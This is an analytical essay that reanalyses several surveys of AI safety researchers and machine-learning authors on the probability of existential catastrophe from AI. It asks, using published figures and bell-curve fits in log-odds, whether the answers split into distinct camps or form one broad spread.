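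The difference between respondents at MIRI and those at other named employers is the survey's best evidence for camps, because it links people's estimates to where they work. But the lowest MIRI answer is 66% and the highest from another named employer is 63%, so the pooled answers show no clear gap between the two groups.

The MIRI respondents' answers to the research question also varied widely, at 26%, 50%, 80%, 96% and 98%. The person who answered 26% shared their colleagues' pessimism about misalignment, giving 66% on that question, but doubted that more research would prevent it. They said that whoever builds the first very powerful AI might apply a safety solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less competitive, or that the problem might have no solution.

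The separation might also be less clean than it looks, because people chose whether to name their employer. All nine answers of 70% or more came from MIRI staff or from five people who named no employer. The spreadsheet doesn't show where those five work. They could be MIRI researchers, in which case the upper end of the distribution is almost entirely one organisation. They could equally be people at OpenAI or FHI who didn't want colleagues to identify them, in which case high estimates are more widespread in the field than the table suggests.

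An upper group can appear or disappear depending on how many people from each organisation take part. The next table includes only the 27 people who named an employer and varies the weight of the MIRI answers. In the last row, each MIRI answer counts 4.4 times, so MIRI makes up half the total.

| Share of MIRI staff | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
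| 5 of 27, as surveyed | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Half | 10 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 9 |

Without MIRI staff, no estimate is above 63%. If MIRI staff made up half the sample, the chart would have a tall second peak between 60% and 80%, and a reader would probably describe the field as split. Only MIRI's share changes between the first row and the last, while each person's estimate stays the same. Bensinger's recipients included 17 MIRI staff, about 15% of the total, and MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they don't seem to have been much more likely to reply than others. But the 15% depends on the choice of organisations, and there is no agreed list of AI safety researchers from which to calculate the right share.

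Respondents could also tick boxes saying they did a lot of technical safety research or a lot of governance and strategy research. The 26 who ticked only the technical box had a median of 35% on the misalignment question, and the ten who ticked only the strategy box had a median of 16.5%. The technical group includes four of the five MIRI respondents, and without them its median is 30%. Estimates ranged from 2% to 98% in the technical group and from 6% to 95% in the strategy group, so they differed much less by type of work than by employer.

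A later survey of a single company shows an even stronger concentration of high estimates. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) polled staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, in April 2023. Twenty-three people from across its teams took part, and 22 answered each question about extinction. One question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 70% and the mean was 59%. The other question also counted deliberate misuse of AI, and had a median of 80% and a mean of 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question.

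The mean is below the median at Conjecture, whereas it is above the median in the surveys of several organisations. Most of Conjecture's answers are high, with a tail of lower ones. At least 11 of the 22 answers about loss of control must be 70% or more. Adding this one small company's answers to Bensinger's would raise the share at 70% or above from 21% to at least 31%. The pooled figure would be rough, because the wording differs, the surveys are two years apart, and Conjecture's respondents weren't all researchers.

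A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Conjecture internal survey* thought the results would look much the same whether or not the risk is really high, because Conjecture's founder was known to put the chance of doom at around 90% and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The commenter advised readers not to change their own estimates because of the survey, and said that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. This argument is mainly about whether the high estimates are correct, but it also affects how we interpret the shape of the distribution. If people sort themselves into organisations by their estimates, we should expect large differences between employers even when opinion across the field forms one broad spread. We therefore can't tell from a difference between MIRI and OpenAI whether people with intermediate estimates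 are missing from the field or just work somewhere else.

Sala describes one set of answers, about when human-level AI will arrive, as "somewhat bimodal". Most of the 18 people who answered chose 2030 or 2035. Those are round years, so the two peaks may come from people rounding their estimates rather than from a disagreement between two groups.

### How respondents read the questions

Respondents' estimates differ partly because they read the questions differently. One FHI strategy researcher answered 10% to the research question and 50% to the misalignment question. They noted that a future could fall far short of its potential because nobody ever built AI advanced enough to improve it. AI systems would then not be doing what people wanted, but only because they couldn't. On what this respondent called the most plausible narrow reading, their 50% would be more like 15%.

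Moving from 50% to 15% is a shift of 1.7 in log-odds, and the standard deviation of all the answers to the misalignment question is also about 1.7. One respondent's choice between two readings can therefore change their answer by as much as respondents typically differ from the average.

Other respondents reported smaller shifts between readings of the question. Another FHI respondent answered 56%, taking the misalignment question to be about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future. They would answer 38% to the literal question, which asks about systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. They pointed out that those people's intentions may be bad, so departing from them could sometimes help. A MIRI respondent who answered 96% expected that the people deploying AI might not care much about the outcome. They still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, and said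 they would otherwise answer about 85%.

FHI's ten answers to the misalignment question look like two clusters, six between 10% and 15% and four between 40% and 56%. Two of the four people in the upper cluster would have answered 15% and 38% on a different reading of the question. With those answers, there would still be a gap, but seven people would be at 15% or below and only three would be above the gap, at 38%, 40% and 50%.

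Respondents interpreted the research question in different ways. An OpenAI respondent who answered 15% asked whether the ten thousand researchers would build the first advanced AI themselves or give a blueprint to someone else, who might ignore it. The respondent assumed a blueprint, but said that if the researchers built the system, the extra effort would help more and the answer would rise to about 30%, the same as the respondent's answer for misalignment. A MIRI respondent who answered 50% had imagined only a world in which safety research was much better than it is, not the enormous effort described in the note.

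Readers had similar trouble when Bensinger published the questions in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* and invited forecasts. One thought the question about research was odd because it blamed a lack of research for a catastrophe that other things, such as better world governance, could also prevent. Another said the note had "completely changed" how they read the question and what they would answer. Some respondents may have skipped the notes, which would be another reason for people with the same view of the risk to give different answers.

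Even the phrase shared by both questions has no fixed threshold. Bensinger thought losing 10% of humanity's potential would count as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for cases where most of the potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger gave no number in the survey, reasoning that most AI catastrophes people worry about would destroy nearly everything, so the threshold would rarely matter. That is probably true for someone who expects extinction, but less so for someone who expects a decent future that could have been far better. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions said they were trying to split the difference between those cases.

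One reader of the results wondered whether some people who gave very high answers had misread the question. It asked for the probability that safety research turns out to be insufficient and most of the future's value is lost as a result, but they might have given the probability of that loss assuming the research is insufficient. Another reader knew at least one researcher who really did hold such a high estimate, and expected that the people who gave those answers meant them. Several respondents' comments support this second view because they give reasons for expecting things to go badly, but only some of the people with high estimates left comments.

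Some respondents also doubted their own numbers. One person at CHAI or UC Berkeley answered 68% and 63%, but said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move these estimates by tens of percentage points. Another spent about three minutes on the answers. As in 2020, this uncertainty could make a real difference between groups harder to detect.

It is also unclear what people think an honest estimate should include. A forum reader suggested asking separately for a person's independent view and for the estimate they would act on after considering other people's opinions, and predicted that the second set of answers would be closer together. Bensinger added that people might cluster more if they retook the survey after seeing the first results. If they are right, part of the spread depends on how much each respondent deferred to colleagues, and a survey in which everyone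 deferred could show a single narrow peak even if their independent views were far apart.

### A prediction that depended on answers of exactly 10%

Before he ran the survey, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. He based this on a 2017 discussion with a researcher outside MIRI. He tested the prediction on the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. Only 11 of them (58%) gave a probability above 10%, including 10 of the 15 (67%) who did technical research.

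He accepted that his prediction had failed, and suggested that the field had probably changed since 2017 and that he should have been less confident. Five of the 11 respondents above 10% worked at MIRI, his own organisation. Only six of the 14 other respondents were above 10%, so the belief that nearly all safety researchers see a substantial risk fitted MIRI better than the rest of the field.

But the size of the miss depends heavily on how answers of exactly 10% are counted. Five of the eight people who weren't above 10% gave that answer. If the prediction had said "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 respondents (84%) would have met it, and Bensinger would have been right. Neither figure is a very precise measure of the field. The same problem affects any split of respondents into optimists and pessimists at a round number, because that number is often the most popular answer.

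### Why the estimates were higher than in 2020

The misalignment question in the 2021 survey had a median estimate of 30% and a mean of 40%, compared with 10% and 23% in the 2020 survey. The 2021 estimates should have been lower, because Clarke and colleagues had asked in 2020 about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars and deliberate misuse. The misalignment question covers only part of this, and so does the research question, at least on most readings.

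Chance is unlikely to fully explain the 17-point difference between the two surveys' means. If the surveys had drawn random samples from the same population, and the 2020 answers were about as spread out as the 2021 ones, that difference would be roughly three times its standard error. The 7-point difference between the 2020 mean and the mean for the research question could easily be due to chance, though the research question should have had the lower answers.

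The larger number of MIRI staff may partly explain why estimates were higher in 2021 than in 2020. They made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021 and one of 43 in 2020. Without them, the 2021 mean among people who named an employer falls from 37% to 28%, which is not far from the 2020 figure. The median is harder to explain, because it is still 26% without them, more than twice the 10% of 2020. If we remove only the identified MIRI staff and keep the people who named no employer, the median stays at 30%. Bensinger remarked that the answers from outside MIRI were surprisingly high.

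The rest of the recipients also differed, with the 2020 survey going to more small organisations and more groups for which advanced AI wasn't the main concern. Clarke and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger included anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them. He thought this might have given him more technical researchers who hadn't thought much about forecasting the risk. It isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the estimates. OpenAI, the one large addition we can check, should have lowered them, since its six respondents had a mean of 21% on the misalignment question.

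The wording might have raised the 2021 answers. Clarke thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", though the two are meant to be equivalent. Clarke also thought some people in 2020 may have had only extinction in mind. Bensinger put more weight on the many low options in the 2020 list of possible answers, which may have pulled estimates down. Both explanations could be true, and both fit the fact that someone in 2020 answered as low as 0.1% while nobody in 2021 went below 1.9%.

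Who ran the survey may also have affected the results. Bensinger worked at MIRI and had just argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the respondents read and post, that someone else's estimates of AI risk were too low. He acknowledged that people who had followed the argument might have anchored on it, or might have wanted to please a survey author whose views they knew. Pessimists might also have been more willing to reply to him. The survey's length may have affected who replied too, since people who are busy or not very interested are more likely to answer a survey with only two questions.

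Another possibility is that researchers usually hold back high estimates. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% when they expected many respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but others may not have. This could explain why estimates published under people's own names are lower than those in Bensinger's survey. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between two anonymous surveys, because people would have to feel freer to give high estimates to Bensinger than to Clarke and colleagues, perhaps because they knew he was a pessimist himself.

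Neither team randomly assigned respondents to different wordings or answer formats, so no one can say how much each difference contributed to the gap between the results. If wording or answer format moved everyone by a similar amount in log-odds, both surveys could reflect the same broad spread of opinion, with answers shifted upward in the 2021 survey. If the gap comes mainly from who took part, the surveys reached different mixtures of groups, and the high answers in 2021 partly reflect people whom the 2020 survey missed. Pooling the two sets of answers could make a difference between surveys look like a division among researchers.

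## The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked upcoming attendees for their catastrophe estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the summit, a small, invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, and describes attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety and existential risk. It doesn't report how many people attended or how many withheld their answers, so its response rate can't be compared with those of the 2020 survey (56%) and the 2021 survey (38%).

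Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the report. The people who published it say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. A check like that is more likely to catch a wrong number than a loose description, and the report describes the shape of the distribution partly in words.

Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34.1% and the median 25%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. As in the two earlier surveys, the answers are right-skewed, with the mean above the median.

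The question did not mention AI, so respondents should have included the risk of other causes ending humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The estimates are therefore an upper limit on the probability respondents would give for AI alone, at least for outcomes before 2100.

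### The "secondary cluster" above 50%

The report calls the distribution right-skewed, with a long tail of high estimates. It gives 20–29% as the most common range but also reports "a secondary cluster at 50%+", including nine people (15%) who answered 70% or more. If that cluster were a real second peak, it would be some of the best evidence so far for distinct camps.

The two ranges aren't comparable, though, because the most common range is ten points wide and "50%+" covers half the scale. The top quarter of the answers starts at 50%, so at least 15 of the 59 people answered 50% or more. That many answers in a ten-point range would be a peak, but spread from 50% to 95%, they could just as well be the tail that the report describes in the same sentence.

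A single broad distribution would put about that many people there. The table compares the published figures with a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 29% with a standard deviation of 1.45. This curve comes close to the published figures, so an I-shaped or two-humped curve isn't needed.

| | Published | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| Median | 25% | 29% |
| Standard deviation | 24.2 points | 24.7 points |
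| Middle half | 14–50% | 13–52% |
| People at 70% or above | 9 | about 7 |
| People below 5% | 0 | about 5 |

Plotted as probabilities, this curve has a single peak near 6% and falls steadily from there up to 100%. It still puts about 16 of 59 people at 50% or above. The differences between the curve and the survey at the median and at the top are small enough to be chance (even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share at 70% or above could be from about 8% to 27%). The curve fits less well at the bottom, where it predicts several answers below 5% and the survey had none.

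A good fit doesn't rule out a second peak, and neither did the 2020 averages. The three columns of the next table are invented sets of 59 answers. All of them match the published mean, median, standard deviation, quartiles and range. Each set also has nine answers at 70% or above and more answers at 20–29% than in any other range.

| Answer | Long tail | Heap at 50% | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
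| 0–9% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10–19% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 20–29% | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 30–39% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 40–49% | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 50–59% | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 70–79% | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 80–89% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 90–100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A writer could describe any of the three sets as having a secondary cluster at 50% or above. In the first, the upper half of the scale is a flat tail. In the second, eleven people answer exactly 50%, perhaps only because they have no idea, and nobody answers in the 60s, which leaves a gap between the nine people at 70% or above and the rest. In the third, only two people answer in the 50s, and the number of answers then rises to a second peak in the 70s.

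A histogram with ten-point bars would be enough to recognise the first set. To show a second peak, it would need a bar somewhere above 50% that is clearly taller than the bars on both sides, and the peak would have to remain if the bars started at 5%, 15% and 25% instead. But a tall bar at 50–59% would not resolve the heaping problem, because it would count answers of exactly 50% together with answers like 57%.

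An analyst would need the 59 individual answers to settle that. They could count the answers of exactly 50%, spread them over nearby values and see whether a dip remains on either side. Even if one did, it could depend on just a few answers in a sample this small. In the third set, moving three answers from the 70s to the 50s removes the second peak.

### Timelines and risk

Distinct camps should also differ on something besides their catastrophe estimates. The survey covered one candidate, the year when respondents expected a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers ranged from 2031 to 2036.

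People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so a linear fit would account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, that correlation is borderline statistically significant. The 2100 deadline for catastrophe probably doesn't explain it, since even the latest answer for AGI was 2045, which leaves 55 years for a catastrophe to happen.

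If respondents were split between a camp that expects AGI soon and fears catastrophe and a camp that expects neither, the correlation would normally be much stronger. They could still be divided over something else, such as how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, but the survey did not ask about that directly.

Timelines made more difference to what respondents wanted the field to do. Respondents rated whether it should spend more or less resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and the average was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and people who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The report divided respondents into two groups close to the median, so this contrast could reflect either a split in the field or preferences that change gradually as timelines lengthen.

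That question was also hard to interpret. A commenter named Jan pointed out that some respondents may have wanted every kind of work to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more of one kind means less of another.

### What respondents meant by "disempowerment"

Respondents disagreed about which futures count as disempowerment. One would not use the term if humans were gone but "reflected human preferences" still had a major influence on the future. Another counted futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, but not futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of those values. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but said this might not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have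 over their time even now.

As in 2021, an estimate can depend heavily on how the respondent interprets the question. In the comments under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the user Buck put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. A person with these views could answer 35% if any takeover counts, or about 9% (35% × 25%) if only extinction does. In log-odds, that gap is about as large as the one between the 50% and 15% that one FHI researcher gave for two readings of the 2021 misalignment question.

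Different readings could create a second peak even among people who assign the same probability to every outcome. Suppose they all give 10% to extinction, 15% to AI systems being in control with human values lost, and 30% to AI systems being in control with most human values surviving. Those who leave out the last outcome will answer 25%, and those who include it will answer 55%. A histogram would show two clusters, roughly where the report places its most common range and its secondary one.

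The report acknowledges that permanent disempowerment isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe if human values survive. That makes the high answers especially hard to compare with those from the 2020 and 2021 surveys, which asked about the loss of the future's value rather than who is in charge.

### No answers below 5%

Nobody in the 2026 results gave an estimate below 5%, though the question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only misalignment. In the 2020 survey, a respondent answered 0.1%, and in 2021, two of the 43 people who gave single numbers put the risk from misalignment at 3% or less.

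The most obvious explanation is selection. People who think the risk is tiny have little reason to make a career of reducing it, and less chance of becoming leaders in the field if they do. A commenter, titotal, made this point and added that researchers who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Another commenter cited a forecasting tournament in which estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from under one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the top and bottom 5% and seven people who answered zero. The forecasters included people with no special interest in AI safety, so their answers can't establish what the field thinks, but they do show that some people who have thought about the question give very low estimates, and a summit of this kind would miss them.

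If selection removed such a group, the remaining answers could form one broad spread even though the wider population of experts has two camps, because the survey would cover only one of them.

But the wording may have raised the lowest answers too. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that all other risks add 4 points, would answer 5%, which would put them in the main group despite their low estimate for AI. The same 4 points would make little difference to someone who already says 50%. Adding other risks therefore compresses the low end of the distribution much more than the high end, at least in log-odds.

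Rounding could also explain some of the gap. Under the bell curve in the table, about five people would be expected to answer below 5%, and the chance of getting none would be under 1%. But if everyone between 2.5% and 5% rounded up to 5%, the expected number below 5% would drop to fewer than two, and finding none would not be surprising.

### Whom the respondents represent

Jan objected mainly to the organisers' choice of participants, who he thought largely agreed with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. By this he meant the outlook common in effective altruism and at Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, two offices where many of the movement's AI safety and research staff have worked. He guessed that this outlook represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also disliked that the organisers invited like-minded people, recommended memos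 by prominent members of the group, polled everyone, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe.

An organiser replied that the description of the group was fair for an event focused on existential risk, but thought Jan overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any. The organiser's impression was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views and that the report conveys this.

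The memos mattered mostly for the questions about priorities, since the ones in dispute promoted work on humans using AI to seize power. For the shape of the catastrophe estimates, the invitations matter more, and on those the reply gave ground without quite answering the objection. Richard Ngo, a researcher who agreed with Jan, said the organiser had misread it. Plenty of people care about existential risk without sharing the outlook Jan described, and Ngo listed five clusters of them:

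- people around MIRI;
- people around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- people who study safety in terms of many interacting AI systems or of society and politics, among whom he put Jan and himself;
- people around Anthropic, who he thought were more favourable to racing ahead with AI.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo also complained that a gathering this large mixes real thought leaders with people who aren't. He would rather know whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and he guessed that the summit would do neither very well nor very badly on that test.

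It isn't clear how the organisers chose people in 2026, but they described the process for an earlier summit. Labenz and Thomson (2023) wrote in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* that a committee of eight advisers picked some of the roughly 160 attendees, and that CEA asked about 25 other people to recommend contacts who might be less well known. They stressed that they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. Recommendations can bring in outsiders, but people tend to know others who think as they do, so a group of like-minded researchers with nobody among the advisers or recommenders could easily be missing.

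The survey could have missed groups with high estimates as well as groups with low ones. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum writer aog describes MIRI, Conjecture, Pause AI and their allies as "united by high p(doom)", and contrasts them with a second cluster, including Constellation and Anthropic, that focuses on practical technical work. If the summit drew mainly on the second cluster, its nine answers of 70% or more would understate how common such views are. Ten more respondents from the first cluster, all answering 70% or more, would raise the share of such answers from 15% to 28%.

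People around MIRI can be hard to recruit for studies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of how people in the field see its problems, included nobody with views similar to those of MIRI staff. The interviewer had approached several of them, but none were available.

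## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a different population: people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their specialty. Few of them are safety researchers, so their answers don't directly measure what the safety field thinks, but the large number of responses makes the surveys useful here. Among the 43 answers in Bensinger's spreadsheet, two or three people could create or remove a gap in the distribution. In 2023, 1,321 people answered a single AI Impacts question about extinction. If a histogram bar is expected to hold 40 of those answers, chance will typically change the count by only about six in either direction, so a large bump would need another explanation.

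Katja Grace has led all four rounds. In 2016 and 2022, her team wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those the team reached, and that checks found little nonresponse bias.

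The fourth round ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied (a 10% response rate), and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

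Every round has included an outcomes question. Respondents suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Since 2022, respondents have also answered one of several randomly assigned extinction questions. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The control version asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome. A third version, added in 2023, adds a 100-year limit to the general question. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general version and a quarter got each of the others.

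| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Outcomes (extremely bad) | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Outcomes (extremely bad) | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

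The 2016 round included only the outcomes question, and the median answer was again 5%. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the outcomes question, and between 41% and 51% did so on the extinction questions, depending on the version. In 2024, with the versions pooled (1,489 answers), 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. This can happen because answers cluster at round numbers. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until half of the answers are 10% or higher, then moves straight to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 50% of answers were already 10% or higher, so a fairly small change in opinion could have doubled the median.

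### One bell curve fits the 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues' charts of the extinction questions show means, medians and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, none of which reveals where answers cluster. Their most detailed chart covers the outcomes question. It shows 800 randomly chosen respondents as thin vertical bars, sorted from most optimistic to most pessimistic, with each bar divided among the five outcomes.

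The published shares for that question allow a crude histogram. About 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, 20% gave from 5% to just under 10%, 28% gave from 10% to just under 25%, and 10% gave 25% or more. The share of respondents per percentage point of probability therefore falls across the four ranges, from about 8% to 4%, 2% and 0.1%. Ranges this wide could hide a small peak, but any peak above 25% could include at most 10% of respondents.

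In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) plotted the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question from 2023 on a logarithmic scale, to compare them with the answers of AI models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half spans 19 points. That range is almost certainly 1% to 20%, since most people give round numbers and the median is 5%.

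In log-odds, 1% is 1.65 below the median and 20% is 1.56 above it, so the middle half is nearly symmetric, as in a bell curve. The next table compares the published figures with a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.4. The curve was fitted to the median and the middle half, so only the last three rows test it.

| General question, 2023 | Published | Single bell curve |
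|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Middle half | 1–20% | 1–21% |
| Middle 90% | 0–70% | 0.1–73% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 23.2 points |

The fit is very close. Plotted as probabilities, the same curve has one peak just above 0% and a tail that keeps falling as the probability rises to 100%. The long upper tail can therefore be explained without a separate group of pessimists.

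This curve is also wider than those that fit the specialist surveys, which had standard deviations of about 1.7 for the misalignment question in 2021 and 1.45 for the safety leaders in 2026. Machine-learning authors include many more people who think the risk is tiny.

Pooling the two populations would produce one peak, at least in log-odds. The safety leaders' curve was centred on 29%, which is 2.0 log-odds units above the machine-learning authors' 5%. Two peaks would require a distance of more than 2.9 units, twice the smaller of the two populations' standard deviations.

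### Heaps at 50% and at zero

The published figures show clear heaping. The medians and the limits of the middle half and the middle 90% are all round numbers. On the outcomes question, 20% of respondents gave answers between 5% and just under 10%, and most of them presumably answered exactly 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used the general question in its own survey, notes that the AI Impacts respondents typed their answers freely. Respondents to the 2020 survey had chosen from a list.

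The summary figures provide very little evidence about whether answers cluster at 50%, because they are consistent with nobody answering exactly 50% and also with nearly a fifth of respondents doing so.

Even a tall bar at 50% wouldn't be good evidence of a camp, because rounding could produce it. Suppose the 1,321 people's real estimates follow the bell curve above. If everyone rounded to the nearest multiple of 10, about 53 people would answer 40%, 42 would answer 50% and 35 would answer 60%, with no rise at 50%. Now suppose half of them round to the nearest of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% instead. About 26 people would then answer 40%, 74 would answer 50% and 17 would answer 60%. The spike at 50% would be far too big to be chance, although nobody's real estimate would have changed.

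An analyst could test whether a spike is real by treating each answer as an interval and trying several widths. The individual answers are on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data, so this test is possible here but not for the 2020 or 2026 surveys. But Kauk compares the spread of the answers without testing for separate peaks, and Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, deals with when AI will reach various milestones. The published figures don't establish a second peak that remains after allowing for heaping.

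Answers of 0% are harder to interpret. At least 5% of respondents to the general question must have given that answer, because the middle 90% of answers starts at 0%. If the middle half starts at 1%, fewer than a quarter gave it. Some of these respondents may think extinction from AI is impossible, which would make them the best candidates for a separate camp. Others may have rounded down from a figure such as 0.3%.

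A single broad distribution could produce many answers of 0% through rounding alone. The bell curve puts about 16% of people below 0.5%, and all of them might round their answer to 0%. Kauk plots every answer from 0% to 0.1% at the bottom of the logarithmic axis, so a cluster there isn't evidence of a real peak.

This problem is worse for the version of the question with the 100-year limit. The middle half of its answers spans 19.9 percentage points, most likely from 0.1% to 20%, so about a quarter of the answers would be at the bottom of Kauk's axis.

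### What the wording changed

AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so differences between their answers show the effect of the wording, which a comparison of the 2020 and 2021 surveys could not show. In 2023, the mean answer to the version about losing control of AI was 3.2 points higher than the mean answer to the general version, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Answers to the version about losing control should have been lower, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

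People often judge a specific story more probable than the general case that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning human inability to control AI may have led respondents to make this error by giving them a particular story to imagine.

The effect was small compared with the disagreement between individuals. If the bell curve keeps its width but its center moves from 5% to 7.5%, its mean is 20% and its standard deviation is 26 points, close to the 19.4% and 26 points for the control version. Half of the estimates are then above 7.5%, and if people round those to at least 10%, the median answer becomes 10%. A shift of 0.4 in log-odds, less than a fifth of the curve's standard deviation on that scale, was therefore enough to double the median.

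These versions differ by only a few words, and the general one is less open to interpretation than some of the questions in the surveys of safety researchers, so wording may have mattered more in those surveys. Still, the experiment suggests that small changes in wording can shift a whole distribution without splitting it.

Answers to the two questions differed more in the upper tail. Only one in ten respondents to the outcomes question gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance, whereas a quarter of those who answered the general extinction question gave extinction at least 20%. We would expect the outcomes question to get higher answers, if anything, because it assumes very advanced AI will exist and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction.

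A likely reason for the gap is that the outcomes question makes people divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who would answer 50% for extinction or disempowerment might give 25% to "extremely bad" and 25% to the milder "on balance bad". Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so different samples can't explain the gap. If the upper tail were made up of committed pessimists, we would expect their share to change less between the two formats.

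### Who gives the high estimates

On the outcomes question, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Because there are so many optimists, they make up more than half of all respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

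If machine-learning authors were divided into people who expect a wonderful future and people who expect a catastrophe, few would give much weight to both outcomes. Their survey answers look quite different from that, which is fairly good evidence against such a division. The answers don't rule out other divisions, since two optimists could disagree about whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 30%.

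Employer made little difference here, although it separated MIRI from everyone else in 2021. Respondents in industry and academia both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, but this comparison is too broad to reveal a small company where nearly everyone is pessimistic. Respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. In log-odds, that gap is less than a third of the standard deviation of the answers, far too small to produce two peaks in the distribution.

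### Researchers who had thought more about the subject

The data don't directly identify safety researchers, but respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, choosing from five options that ran from "very little" to "a great deal". On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for people in the top two categories and 5% for those in the bottom two. These medians differ by 0.6 in log-odds, about a quarter of the standard deviation, so estimates must vary much more within each group than between the groups.

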